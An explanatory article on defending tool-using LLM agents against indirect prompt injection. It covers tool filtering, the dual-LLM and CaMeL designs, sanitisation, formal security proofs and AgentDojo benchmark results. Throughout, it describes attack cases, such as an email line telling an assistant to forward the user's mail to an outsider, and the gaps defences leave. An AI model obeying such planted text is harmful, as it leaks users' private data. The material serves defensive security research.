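# Limiting an AI agent's tools and isolating untrusted documents as defences against prompt injection

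## Prompt injection, tool-calling agents and the three defences

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which an attacker's text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. An attacker with access to the software can type the text directly into it. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the software because they plant the text in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an incoming email or a shared file.

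Prompt injection matters most for agents. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results. A *tool* is a function the agent can call, such as reading an inbox or sending an email. An agent that follows a planted instruction can email private files to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer.

Developers can train or prompt a model to ignore planted instructions more often, or they can change the system around it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for changing the system. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences rely on the current kind of language model. Three system-level defences are giving the agent only the tools its task needs, keeping untrusted documents away from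 any model that holds consequential tools, and cleaning documents before the agent reads them.

### The agent loop

Consider an assistant with three tools. It can read the user's email, send email and read the user's calendar. The user asks it to summarise the inbox, and the work goes through these steps:

1. The assistant's software sends the model the user's request, together with a description of each tool.
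2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the email-reading tool and its arguments.
3. The software runs the tool and gets back the text of the messages.
4. The software sends the model the whole exchange so far, now with the messages added.
5. The model replies with the finished summary, or with another tool call (say, to look up a meeting that one message mentions), in which case the software returns to step 3.

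Two developer guides, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe essentially this loop. When the developer supplies a tool, the model only outputs a request to use it, and ordinary software carries out the request. The developer's code also sends the list of available tools each time it calls the model, so the developer can shorten the list for any call.

Injection enters at step 4, where anyone who knows the user's address can write part of the text the model receives. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the strangers' emails deserve very different degrees of trust. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the software nevertheless joins them into a single sequence of tokens, all processed by the same layers of the model. Suppose one email contains a line, addressed to the assistant, asking it to forward the user's recent mail to an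 outside address. The model may ignore the line or mention it in the summary. It may also reply at step 5 with a call to the email-sending tool. That call looks just like one the user wanted, and the software runs it. Often no person is watching. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define an agentic system partly as one that people check much less often than it acts.

SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written site executes them. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's input to the database separately so that the database engine cannot interpret it as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models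 allow no such fix. A database distinguishes instructions from data, whereas a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but the underlying technology still has no such distinction. The article therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and designing the rest of the system on that assumption.

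### Giving the agent fewer tools

The assistant needs only one of its three tools to summarise an inbox. If the software withholds the other two, the planted line can still fool the model, but the model cannot send anything, so the attacker can do little more than spoil the summary.

*Least privilege*, the security principle that a component gets only the permissions its job requires, is much older than language models. The usual source is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", which lists it among eight design principles. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies that list to agents. The principle was already in circulation by 1973, when Saltzer credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "PRINCIPLE OF LEAST PRIVILEGE" AND MULTICS*, a short memo about an early time-sharing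 operating system. Saltzer argued that the principle reduces the auditing needed, because if one program cannot affect another, nobody has to inspect the first to certify the second. He also reported that he had so far found no case in which the principle seriously conflicted with what the system was supposed to do.

Permissions are harder to limit for an agent than for an operating-system component. A developer knows what the component is for while writing it, but an agent's task depends on what the user types, so a person or a program has to work out which permissions each request needs. There are two ways to do this.

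The developer can fix the toolset once. Popa (2026), in *AI Security Lecture 4*, teaching material from a Berkeley computer security course, gives the example of a feature that summarises new messages every time the user logs in. The prompt never changes, so the developer leaves email access on and permanently turns off payments, file storage and smart-home controls. No model chooses the tools, and no injection can change the selection. The drawback is that a product with several jobs needs a toolset that covers all of them. If the assistant must also answer mail, the fixed toolset has to include the sending tool, which then remains available during every summary.

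The alternative is to choose the tools afresh for each request. A *tool filter* picks the tools a task needs before the model reads any untrusted content, and withholds the rest. The order is essential because, as Popa points out, a model that reads the emails first can be tricked by an injection into thinking the task needs every tool. The filter depends on a model to interpret the request, and if it picks too few tools, the agent can't finish the task. Even so, the method did well in an early trial. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases with a filter in place.

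A person can also write the list for each task. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which uses an operating-system kernel to enforce the restriction, takes each task's tools from the benchmark's reference solution and describes the result as "what a careful author would grant". This is a fair way to measure what a perfect list would achieve, but a deployed assistant has no reference solution to consult.

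For some requests, no list of allowed tools drawn up in advance is an adequate defence. *Trident* (2026) sorts requests by how much of the task depends on the documents. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies the whole task. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the sender and the subject, but the actions come from the email. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look, and for requests like that one, no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's. The inbox assistant receives the same range of requests. It needs one tool to write a summary, but all three to "reply to anyone who wants to move a meeting". For that request, even a tool filter that works perfectly will allow all three, including the one an attacker most wants.

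### Separating reading from acting, and cleaning the documents

David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a model reading email from strangers should not be able to send mail from the user's account, because nobody would let those strangers do so.

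The second defence builds this rule into the system with two models. The *reader* processes untrusted content and has no consequential tools. The *actor* has the consequential tools and does not receive raw untrusted content. Many papers call them the quarantined and the privileged model, after the dual-LLM pattern Willison proposed in 2023. In the running example, the reader receives the messages and writes the summary, which the software shows to the user. The actor, which could send email, never receives the planted line.

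When the user only wants a summary of the inbox, isolating the emails in a separate reader model hardly differs from filtering tools, since an agent whose only tool reads email can't act on anything it reads. The defences differ when the user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox and send the summary to a colleague, Jo. A tool filter must then leave the sending tool available to the model that reads the mail. With two models, the actor model takes Jo's address from the user's request and attaches the reader's summary without reading it. An injection can still corrupt the summary but can't change who receives it. This protection holds only if the actor never reads the summary, because free text from the reader can carry the injection into the actor's prompt.

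The third defence, *sanitisation*, removes or rewrites suspicious parts of a document before the agent reads it. In the running example, it adds a step between steps 3 and 4, in which a program or another model deletes the planted line and passes on the rest of the email. The agent itself is unchanged, so it keeps all three tools and can take on any request. But if the program or model misses the line and no other defence is present, the agent is as exposed as it was before.

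The cleaner can also remove text the user needs. A colleague's email saying "please forward the contract to the lawyers" contains an instruction that a good summary must include. David C advises caution about any filter that blocks known bad phrases, because an attack can be reworded in endless ways. An attack may not even contain a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats planted instructions as the best-known case of a broader fault, in which the model mistakes an attacker's data for some other part of its context.

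### What the attacker can and cannot do

Claims about these defences depend on a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker controls and which parts of the system the defender may trust. Most studies of indirect injection share the threat model that *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) summarises as an adversary who "controls content, not code". They assume that the user is honest, the tools work as described, and the software that runs them is sound. They treat what the tools return as *untrusted content*, meaning any text an outsider could have written.

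*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) divides tools into those that only read and those with side effects. Injections arrive through the first kind, such as tools that fetch a web page or open a file. Attackers want to use the second kind, such as tools that send email or delete a file. The inbox assistant has both, since it can read email and send it. Its calendar is harder to classify. *Trident* allows an administrator to declare a user's own calendar trusted, provided no attacker can write to it, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers doesn't qualify.

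The shared threat model excludes tools that are themselves malicious. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the benchmarks MCPTox and ASB include such tools, while AgentDojo has only honest tools that return poisoned text. The omission matters especially for the first two defences. According to OpenAI's guide, tool definitions enter the model's system message, so a hostile description would reach a tool filter or an actor that had never seen a document. A good score under the shared threat model is therefore no evidence that an agent can safely load tools from unknown suppliers.

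### Measuring security and usefulness together

The experiments use three rates. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and *utility under attack* is the share it completes when an injection is present.

ASR alone can mislead badly. Take some invented figures for the email assistant, with 100 ordinary requests and 100 attacked runs:

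| Version of the assistant | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Defence A | 76% | 70% | 5% |
| Defence B | 10% | 9% | 1% |

Defence B has the lowest ASR of the three because it hardly ever does anything. An assistant that was switched off would have an even lower ASR, zero. Compared with A, B stops four more attacks per 100 attacked runs but abandons 66 more ordinary requests per 100.

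Weak models can also appear secure without any defence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models in their tests tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because a weak model that accepts the attacker's instructions often fails to carry them out. A low ASR can therefore reflect incompetence, so comparisons between defences are most reliable when they use the same underlying model. Many papers do not supply the figures needed for a fair comparison. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found ASR to be the most common metric in the work it covers, but only 19 of the papers reporting it also gave a utility figure measured under the same attack.

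Papers define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent completes the user's task and the attack causes no side effects. Other papers count any attacked run in which the agent completes the user's task. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses this looser definition, notes that utility and attack success are not mutually exclusive. An assistant that writes a perfect summary and also forwards the mail to the attacker counts towards both rates.

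### AgentDojo

Most experiments on these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark released by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own data and tools. The office workspace, for instance, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive with invented contents. A *user task* is a request from the user, such as counting today's appointments. An *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as getting a security code sent to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, and each pair is one attack case.

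| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In an attack case, the benchmark places the injection text inside data that the agent will fetch during its task. When the run ends, fixed checking functions compare the simulated workplace before and after to see, for example, whether an email went to the attacker's address or the new appointment is in the calendar. For the user's task, they also inspect the agent's answer. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided that because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

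The benchmark's design has weaknesses that affect how to read the results. The tasks are mostly short. *AgentDyn* (2026) puts the average at three steps, although the longest need up to 18 tool calls. Some injections also overwrite information that the user's task requires. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a request to pay a bill, where the planted text replaces the bill's contents, so even an agent that ignores the attack cannot pay. Utility under attack then falls for a reason unrelated to the defence. Results also depend on the version of the benchmark. *SecOPD* uses version 1.2.1, which has 949 cases, 560 of them in the office workspace. That raises the workspace's share from 38% to 59%, so the overall ASR is not directly comparable with one from the earlier version.

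A further difficulty is the choice of attack. A *static attack* uses the same injection text against every defence, while in an *adaptive attack* the attacker revises the text in response to how the defended system behaves. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, and warned that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any one particular attack. Their main experiments still used a generic injection text, which many later papers have reused.

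The original scores come from 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B. Even without an attack, these models failed at many of the user tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the most, followed closely by GPT-4o. Against GPT-4o, the generic injection text succeeded 47.7% of the time when it correctly named both the user and the model, and attacks in the Slack workplace succeeded 92% of the time. OpenAI's guide now uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples, so the 2024 scores are a poor indication of how often a current agent completes its tasks or follows an injected instruction.

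## What the designs guarantee before any test

Ordinary software enforces some properties of a defence no matter how the model behaves. Unlike AgentDojo's scores, these properties don't depend on which model runs the agent or which injection text the tester chose. They hold even against untried attacks, as long as the designer's assumptions are true of the real system.

### Limits on tools

A tool limit blocks any attack that requires a tool the software does not permit during the task. Even if the attacker has completely hijacked the model, the software will not run the call. For the inbox summary, the software permits only the email-reading tool, so an attacker cannot make the agent forward the mail, which also requires the sending tool.

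The condition applies only to attacks that work through tool calls. An injection that falsifies the summary needs no further tool, so no tool limit stops it. An attacker can also reach some goals by several routes. If the agent could leak a private note through an email or a calendar invitation, the limit has to block both.

When A lies inside P, limiting tools does not block the attack, and the outcome depends on whether the model follows the injected instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues report that in 17% of AgentDojo's 629 cases, or about 107, the tools the user's task requires are also enough for the attack. A filter that always picked exactly the tools the task requires would therefore stop the attack in the other 522 or so, whatever the injection text, which would limit its ASR to about 17%.

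With a filter, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 7.5% of cases, or about 47. If all 47 were among the 107 cases where a perfect filter could not help, the attack succeeded in 44% of those, compared with 47.7% of cases with no defence. The comparison is rough because the real filter was a model that could pick the wrong tools, but it suggests that the filter reduced the number of cases where the attack could work without making the model more resistant in the rest.

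The 17% figure depends on the benchmark's cases. In many of them, the user wants the agent to read something, while the attacker wants it to send or change something. The figure would probably be higher for an assistant whose users mostly ask it to reply to messages, make bookings and make payments.

Somebody must also draw up P in advance, which Debenedetti and colleagues point out is impossible when the result of one tool call determines what the agent must do next. They also describe a problem with long sessions, which AgentDojo does not test. If a user sets several tasks without clearing the agent's context, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait for a task that brings the right tools. The attacker can then use any tool the software permits while the injected text remains in the context. For example, if an assistant summarises the inbox with one tool and then emails Jo with another,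 both tools are available to the attacker.

### A proof about revoking tools

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) turns arguments like these into theorems and checks them with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorems cover agents that follow a fixed plan, which a trusted component makes from the user's request before any untrusted content arrives. A trusted monitor allows or denies every tool call.

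A proof needs a definition of "secure", and the classical one, *noninterference*, is too strict. It requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. That rules out an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times, even when the user wants it to. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is *relatively secure* if the reference agent could also leak anything the real agent leaks. More exactly, if an injection lets the attacker tell two possible values of the private data apart, some input to the reference agent must also let the attacker tell them apart.

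This definition can be permissive. Suppose the plan lets outsiders guess a secret number and tells them whether they were right. An injection that reveals the number outright still counts as relatively secure, because outsiders could already have told any two possible numbers apart with some guess. Dongol gives a stricter, "uniform" definition that rules this out, and the main theorem about tool limits holds under it.

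That theorem is about a *fence*, a tool limit that takes effect partway through a task. The agent starts with all its tools, and the monitor revokes the dangerous ones when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the fence covers every tool an injection can make the agent call, and the monitor never restores any of them, every plan is relatively secure. This holds whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction.

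The proof has several conditions:

- Each injection triggers a single tool call.
- The model does not decide when to obey by looking at private data or at the monitor's refusals.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing and not the refused calls.
- The harm is a leak. An injection that deletes files without revealing anything is outside the theorem.

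An agent is safe only if it gives up its sending tool before it first reads untrusted content. Dongol models an agent that reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up the tool. An injected call can send the secret before the tool is gone. If the agent instead gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected call can still send any private data the agent already held.

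The danger in long sessions also appears in the formal model. Each day, one agent reads a private report and then an email, and each new report restores its sending tool. On the second day, the first email is still in the context, so an injection in it can make the agent send out the new report. Restoring the tool only in a fresh session fixes this, provided the software also erases everything else the model has kept from untrusted content, including any long-term memory.

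A fence does not interfere with a task if the plan never uses the revoked tools after reading untrusted documents. But if the user wants the agent to read an email and reply to it, the fence blocks the reply. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same ability. Under this definition, even a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure.

### The dual-LLM pattern

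Separating the reader from the actor can keep the sending tool available. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the arrangement that later designs build on. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between the two models. A request to summarise the latest email goes through these steps:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the actor.
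2. The actor asks for the latest email and names a variable, VAR1, to hold it.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores the text as VAR1, without showing it to the actor.
4. The actor asks for a summary of VAR1 from the reader.
5. The controller puts the text of the email into the reader's prompt and runs the reader.
6. The controller stores the answer as VAR2 and tells the actor only that the summary is ready.
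7. The actor asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.
8. The controller inserts the summary and displays it.

The actor handles variable names but not their contents. Willison assumes the reader may "go rogue at any moment", but because it has no tools, a hijacked reader can only return bad text. The actor may see the reader's output only when the reader's job is to choose from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can then check that the answer is on the list before passing it on. A hijacked reader can still choose the wrong category, but it cannot send the actor text of its own.

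Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the actor defeats the protection. The user also sees the reader's output, so a corrupted summary could persuade them to paste private data into an attacker's website. Displaying an image from an attacker's server can also leak data through the image's address. Willison therefore wanted the controller to restrict links and images as well.

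### Six patterns with one principle

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalise the idea. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, they argue, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that do this to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if the text is in a result |
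| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the data that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The actor handles untrusted text only by reference | Corrupt a value that the actor passes on |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and readers | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
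| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

The other patterns mainly concern injections in documents, but the last addresses injections in the user's own prompt, where the user may have pasted text from a malicious page.

A fixed plan restricts an agent more than a tool filter does. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", a filter has to permit both reading the calendar and sending email, so an injection in a calendar entry might get the agent to write to anyone. Under plan-then-execute, the agent commits to one calendar read and one email to John's address before it sees the calendar. The injection can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can still alter the body of the email, so John may receive false or meaningless text.

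Map-reduce restricts the content too. Suppose the agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model looks at each file and answers only yes or no, and another model then writes the email about the files marked yes. At most, a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by planting a fake invoice. The pattern works because the task needs only a yes or no for each file. A task that required the first model to report what each file said would have to let much more information through.

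By design, agents built with any of the six patterns cannot do arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine which patterns suit each of ten applications. An email and calendar assistant can use three of the six, but they apply only the dual-LLM pattern to a software engineering agent.

### CaMeL's fixed program and origin labels

The dual-LLM pattern has a gap that its inventor missed. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how Google DeepMind exposed this gap and tried to close it with its CaMeL system. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and say that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The actor can't read the notes, so the reader has to extract the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the reader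 may return the attacker's address instead. The actor then follows the user's plan exactly but sends the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL handles such a request as follows:

1. The actor sees only the user's request and writes a program for it in a restricted version of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program, which can call tools and ask the reader to extract information in a stated format, such as an email address.
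3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from another inherits its labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

An attacker's email address passes the format check because it is valid, but its label records that it came from the notes, which an outsider may have altered. A policy can let the assistant send email freely only to recipients the user already trusts, and make it ask for approval before sending to anyone else. This is *information-flow control*, in which software labels data by origin and refuses it where that origin is not allowed.

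Someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries about asking this of ordinary users, and admits that he has trouble with such policies himself after two decades of work on application security. Frequent approval requests are also a risk, because tired users start to approve everything. Both problems grow with the number of tasks that legitimately take a recipient, an amount or a file name from a document.

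### What separation proves

Dongol also builds a formal model of the dual-LLM pattern. In the model, the attacked agent and the reference agent run the same plan and differ only in the reader's answers, so an injection cannot add a tool call. This follows directly from how the model is set up. A real product has the property only if its controller keeps the reader's text away from the actor.

In the same model, an injection can leak private data without adding a call. In one example, the plan reads the user's private notes and an outsider's email, passes both to the reader to write a reply, and sends that reply to the outsider. An uncompromised reader would base the reply only on the email, but a hijacked one can quote the notes in it, and the plan then emails them to the outsider. The separation between the models does not stop attacker text from changing a value the plan uses.

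Adding labels in CaMeL's style makes this agent secure whatever the reader does, but the outsider never gets an answer. The reader's input includes the private notes, so the interpreter labels the reader's answer private and the monitor blocks it from being sent, even when it is a legitimate reply. The protection fails if the attacker can see blocked calls and their contents.

Labels on data can also miss information that a decision reveals. Dongol changes the plan so that it sends the outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the reader's answer. Both constants are public, so either message passes the check. A hijacked reader can base its answer on the private notes, so the message sent reveals one bit of them. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to stop such leaks by also labelling values with the conditions that controlled them, but Dongol has not modelled it.

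In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) find subtler gaps of the same kind in CaMeL. Its interpreter labels a variable when a program changes it, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, which adds no label. The labelled interpreter also runs inside a retry loop that has no labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit. No theorem rules out such gaps in CaMeL, and its developers call for a formal treatment. Garby and colleagues conclude more broadly that a guarantee about labelled data does not cover the unlabelled parts of a system.

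They also object that building the split between two models into the architecture, as CaMeL and FIDES (another system with origin labels) do, is rigid. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for one agent loop. CaMeL is more flexible because its actor writes a new program for each request, but it has no comparable theorem. Neither has a proof that covers arbitrary programs that agents write.

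Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. A program can start a temporary copy of a conversation, use it to read something untrusted, and then discard it. It can also clear a conversation. Programmers can therefore isolate untrusted text when a task requires it, without permanently separating two models. Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and check the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Roughly, this means that changing the secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of the public outputs, and the same holds for untrusted inputs and trusted outputs. The theorem does not cover what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes.

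Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda includes an explicit command that marks a value as trusted. An auditor can search for every use of the command, and using it does not weaken the guarantee about secrets. In AgentDojo's banking workplace, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

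The objection is fair about flexibility, but a fixed architecture is easier to review because it has only one boundary between reader and actor to inspect, whereas each LLMbda program may draw that boundary somewhere else. The theorem ensures that the labels follow the data correctly, but not that a programmer has written a sensible policy for what each label permits.

### Two rules of thumb

Most people who connect tools to an agent will never write a policy or a proof. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers them a simpler test. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, also takes in text that an outsider could have written, and has some channel to the outside world. An injected instruction can then make the agent fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

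In one of Dongol's formal examples, a summarising agent is relatively secure if it has only the inbox tool or only a tool for fetching web pages, but it leaks if it has both. A tool's safety depends on what else the agent has, so checking tools one at a time is not enough. The combination is easy to create by accident. A tool that reads email supplies both private data and text from strangers, and anything that requests a web address, even to load an image, can send data out.

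Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to other kinds of harm. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that has two of the three properties. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. Without C, it can send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens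 internal systems. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Willison (2025), the trifecta's author, welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* because it covers agents that change things as well as agents that leak data. Commenting there as simonw, he soon objected to a diagram that marked the combination of A and C as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without any private data. Meta's text is more modest than the diagram. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege that is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of injection.

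The security of an approval step also depends on what the user approves. Dongol compares two versions of an agent that needs the user's approval to send a reply. In one, approval permits the next email whatever it contains, so an injection can make the agent send private data instead of the reply. In the other, the user approves the exact reply, and the agent can send nothing else. Dongol proves the second version secure against an attacker who cannot observe timing, provided the model eventually stops obeying the injection. The proof also assumes that the user's approval is genuine, which is not true of a person who clicks "yes" to everything.

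### Why cleaning gives no comparable guarantee

A perfect sanitiser would be better than any of these designs. According to Dongol, it would have to leave no text that the model would treat as an instruction. The agent would then take exactly the same steps as the reference agent, under every plan and every monitor, and could keep all its tools.

This condition depends on both the sanitiser and the agent's model. A model that treated every text as an instruction would defeat any sanitiser. As Dongol puts it, a sanitiser moves the assumption about the model but does not remove it. A tool limit needs no such assumption, because it works the same way whether or not the model follows injected instructions.

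Marking untrusted text instead of deleting parts of it has the same problem. *Spotlighting* re-encodes or labels the text and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. Dongol proves that for every reversible marking, there is a possible model that responds to the marked text just as another model would respond to the original. Spotlighting therefore works if the model ignores instructions in marked text, and nobody can prove from the design that it will.

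A sanitiser that is itself a language model has to read the untrusted document, so an injection can target it. It then passes free text to an agent that holds tools. Willison's dual-LLM pattern forbids this direct connection between the model that reads untrusted text and the model that acts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that such filters make attacks harder, since the attacker must deceive both the filter and the agent, but they class them as heuristics that cannot guarantee to stop every attack.

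A high detection rate does not change this. Willison argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks gets "a failing grade" in application security, because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better. The filter may still be worth having, especially against attackers who try only once, but its value has to be measured.

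Software can guarantee that no injected instruction reaches the agent when the agent needs only a value in a fixed format. If the task requires the total on an invoice, a short program can check that the model reading the invoice returns a number and reject anything else, though a false total would still pass. Summarising a letter or answering a question about a contract requires ordinary sentences, and no comparable check can tell which sentences a model will follow as instructions.

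## Experiments that shorten the tool list for each task

A proof about tool limits assumes that the list of permitted tools is already given. In practice, a model usually has to write that list, and it can leave out a tool the user needs or keep one the attacker wants. Researchers have tested AgentDojo's tool filter on seven models. With one model, the filter did not reduce the agent's task success, but with another, the agent failed three quarters of its tasks.

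### How AgentDojo's filter works

The filter works in two stages. The first stage is a single extra model call that chooses the tools, and the second is the ordinary agent loop with a shorter tool list. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the work goes like this:

1. The software sends the model the user's request and the full list of tools, and asks for the names of the tools the task needs.
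2. The model replies with those names, separated by commas. Here it should name only the tool that reads email.
3. The software compares the names with the real list and withholds every tool the model did not name.
4. The software starts the agent loop, in which the same model now works on the request with the remaining tools.

In AgentDojo's office workspace, a correct answer at step 2 cuts 24 tools to one.

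The three-sentence instruction in step 1 uses "relevant" in one sentence and "necessary" in the next to describe the tools the model should name, and it contains no warning that the agent will lose any tool the model omits. This makes mistakes possible on tasks that need several tools. In the banking workplace, for example, one user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The payment tool is an obvious choice, but the model has to think through the task to realise that the agent also needs the file-reading tool, because the account number is in the bill. If the model names only the payment tool, the agent cannot pay the bill correctly.

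### The first result, from 2024

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the filter with GPT-4o on all 629 attack cases, and the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 7.5%. One table in their paper gives the undefended rate for the same attack as 57.7%. The lower figure is probably right, because *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) reports 300 successful attacks in the 629 public logs, which is 47.7%. With the filter, the agent completed the user's task in 56.3% of attacked runs, compared with 50.1% without it.

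Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the low attack success rate to the many cases in which the user's task only reads data but the attack has to change or send something. Shavit classified the benchmark's 69 distinct tools and found that 44 only read the user's own data, while 24 change something or send something out. Shavit counts the remaining tool, which fetches web pages, separately because a web address can carry data out. When the user's task only reads their own data, a correct tool list therefore leaves out all 25 tools that could do damage.

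Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, checked how often the attacker needs an extra tool. They compared the tool calls that each user task requires with those that each attack requires:

| Workplace | Attack needs a tool the task does not | Attack needs only the task's tools | No comparable tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 222 | 18 | 0 |
| Slack | 86 | 19 | 0 |
| Travel agency | 114 | 6 | 20 |
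| Banking | 102 | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 524 | 85 | 20 |

In the 85 cases, the attacker typically uses the same tool as the task but changes an argument, such as the account that receives a payment. Even a perfect filter cannot block these cases or the 20 where the attack involves no comparable tool call, which together make up about 17% of the total. The task's own tools are enough for the attack in 29% of banking cases, compared with 7.5% in the office workspace, so an experiment that uses only the banking tasks is a harder test of the filter's security than the full benchmark.

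### Later measurements of the same filter

Shavit used the 2024 logs to score the benchmark's built-in defences on 76 of the 97 user tasks, having set the other 21 aside for development. The filter's ASR was 6.5% (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 9.3%). Benign utility was 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. A classifier that stops the agent when it detects an injection had a similar ASR of 7.9%, but cut benign utility to 42.1%. Shavit analysed the same GPT-4o runs, so these figures are a check on the original result rather than a replication.

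Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran new experiments with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, in the banking workplace. They ran each of the 144 attack cases twice and each of the 16 user tasks three times without an attack. The filter cut the number of successful attacks from 134 to 34 out of 288. Without an attack, the agent completed the task in 28 of 48 runs with the filter, down from 38 with no defence. Of the four defences they compared, only the filter left the agent completing fewer tasks under attack than it did with no defence.

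The filter reduced utility far more in *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026), which used DeepSeek-chat on the same banking tasks. Yin tried four stock injection texts on each case, for 576 attacked runs. With the filter, no attack succeeded, but utility fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. The 25.0% is probably utility under attack, because its confidence interval is as narrow as 576 runs would make it.

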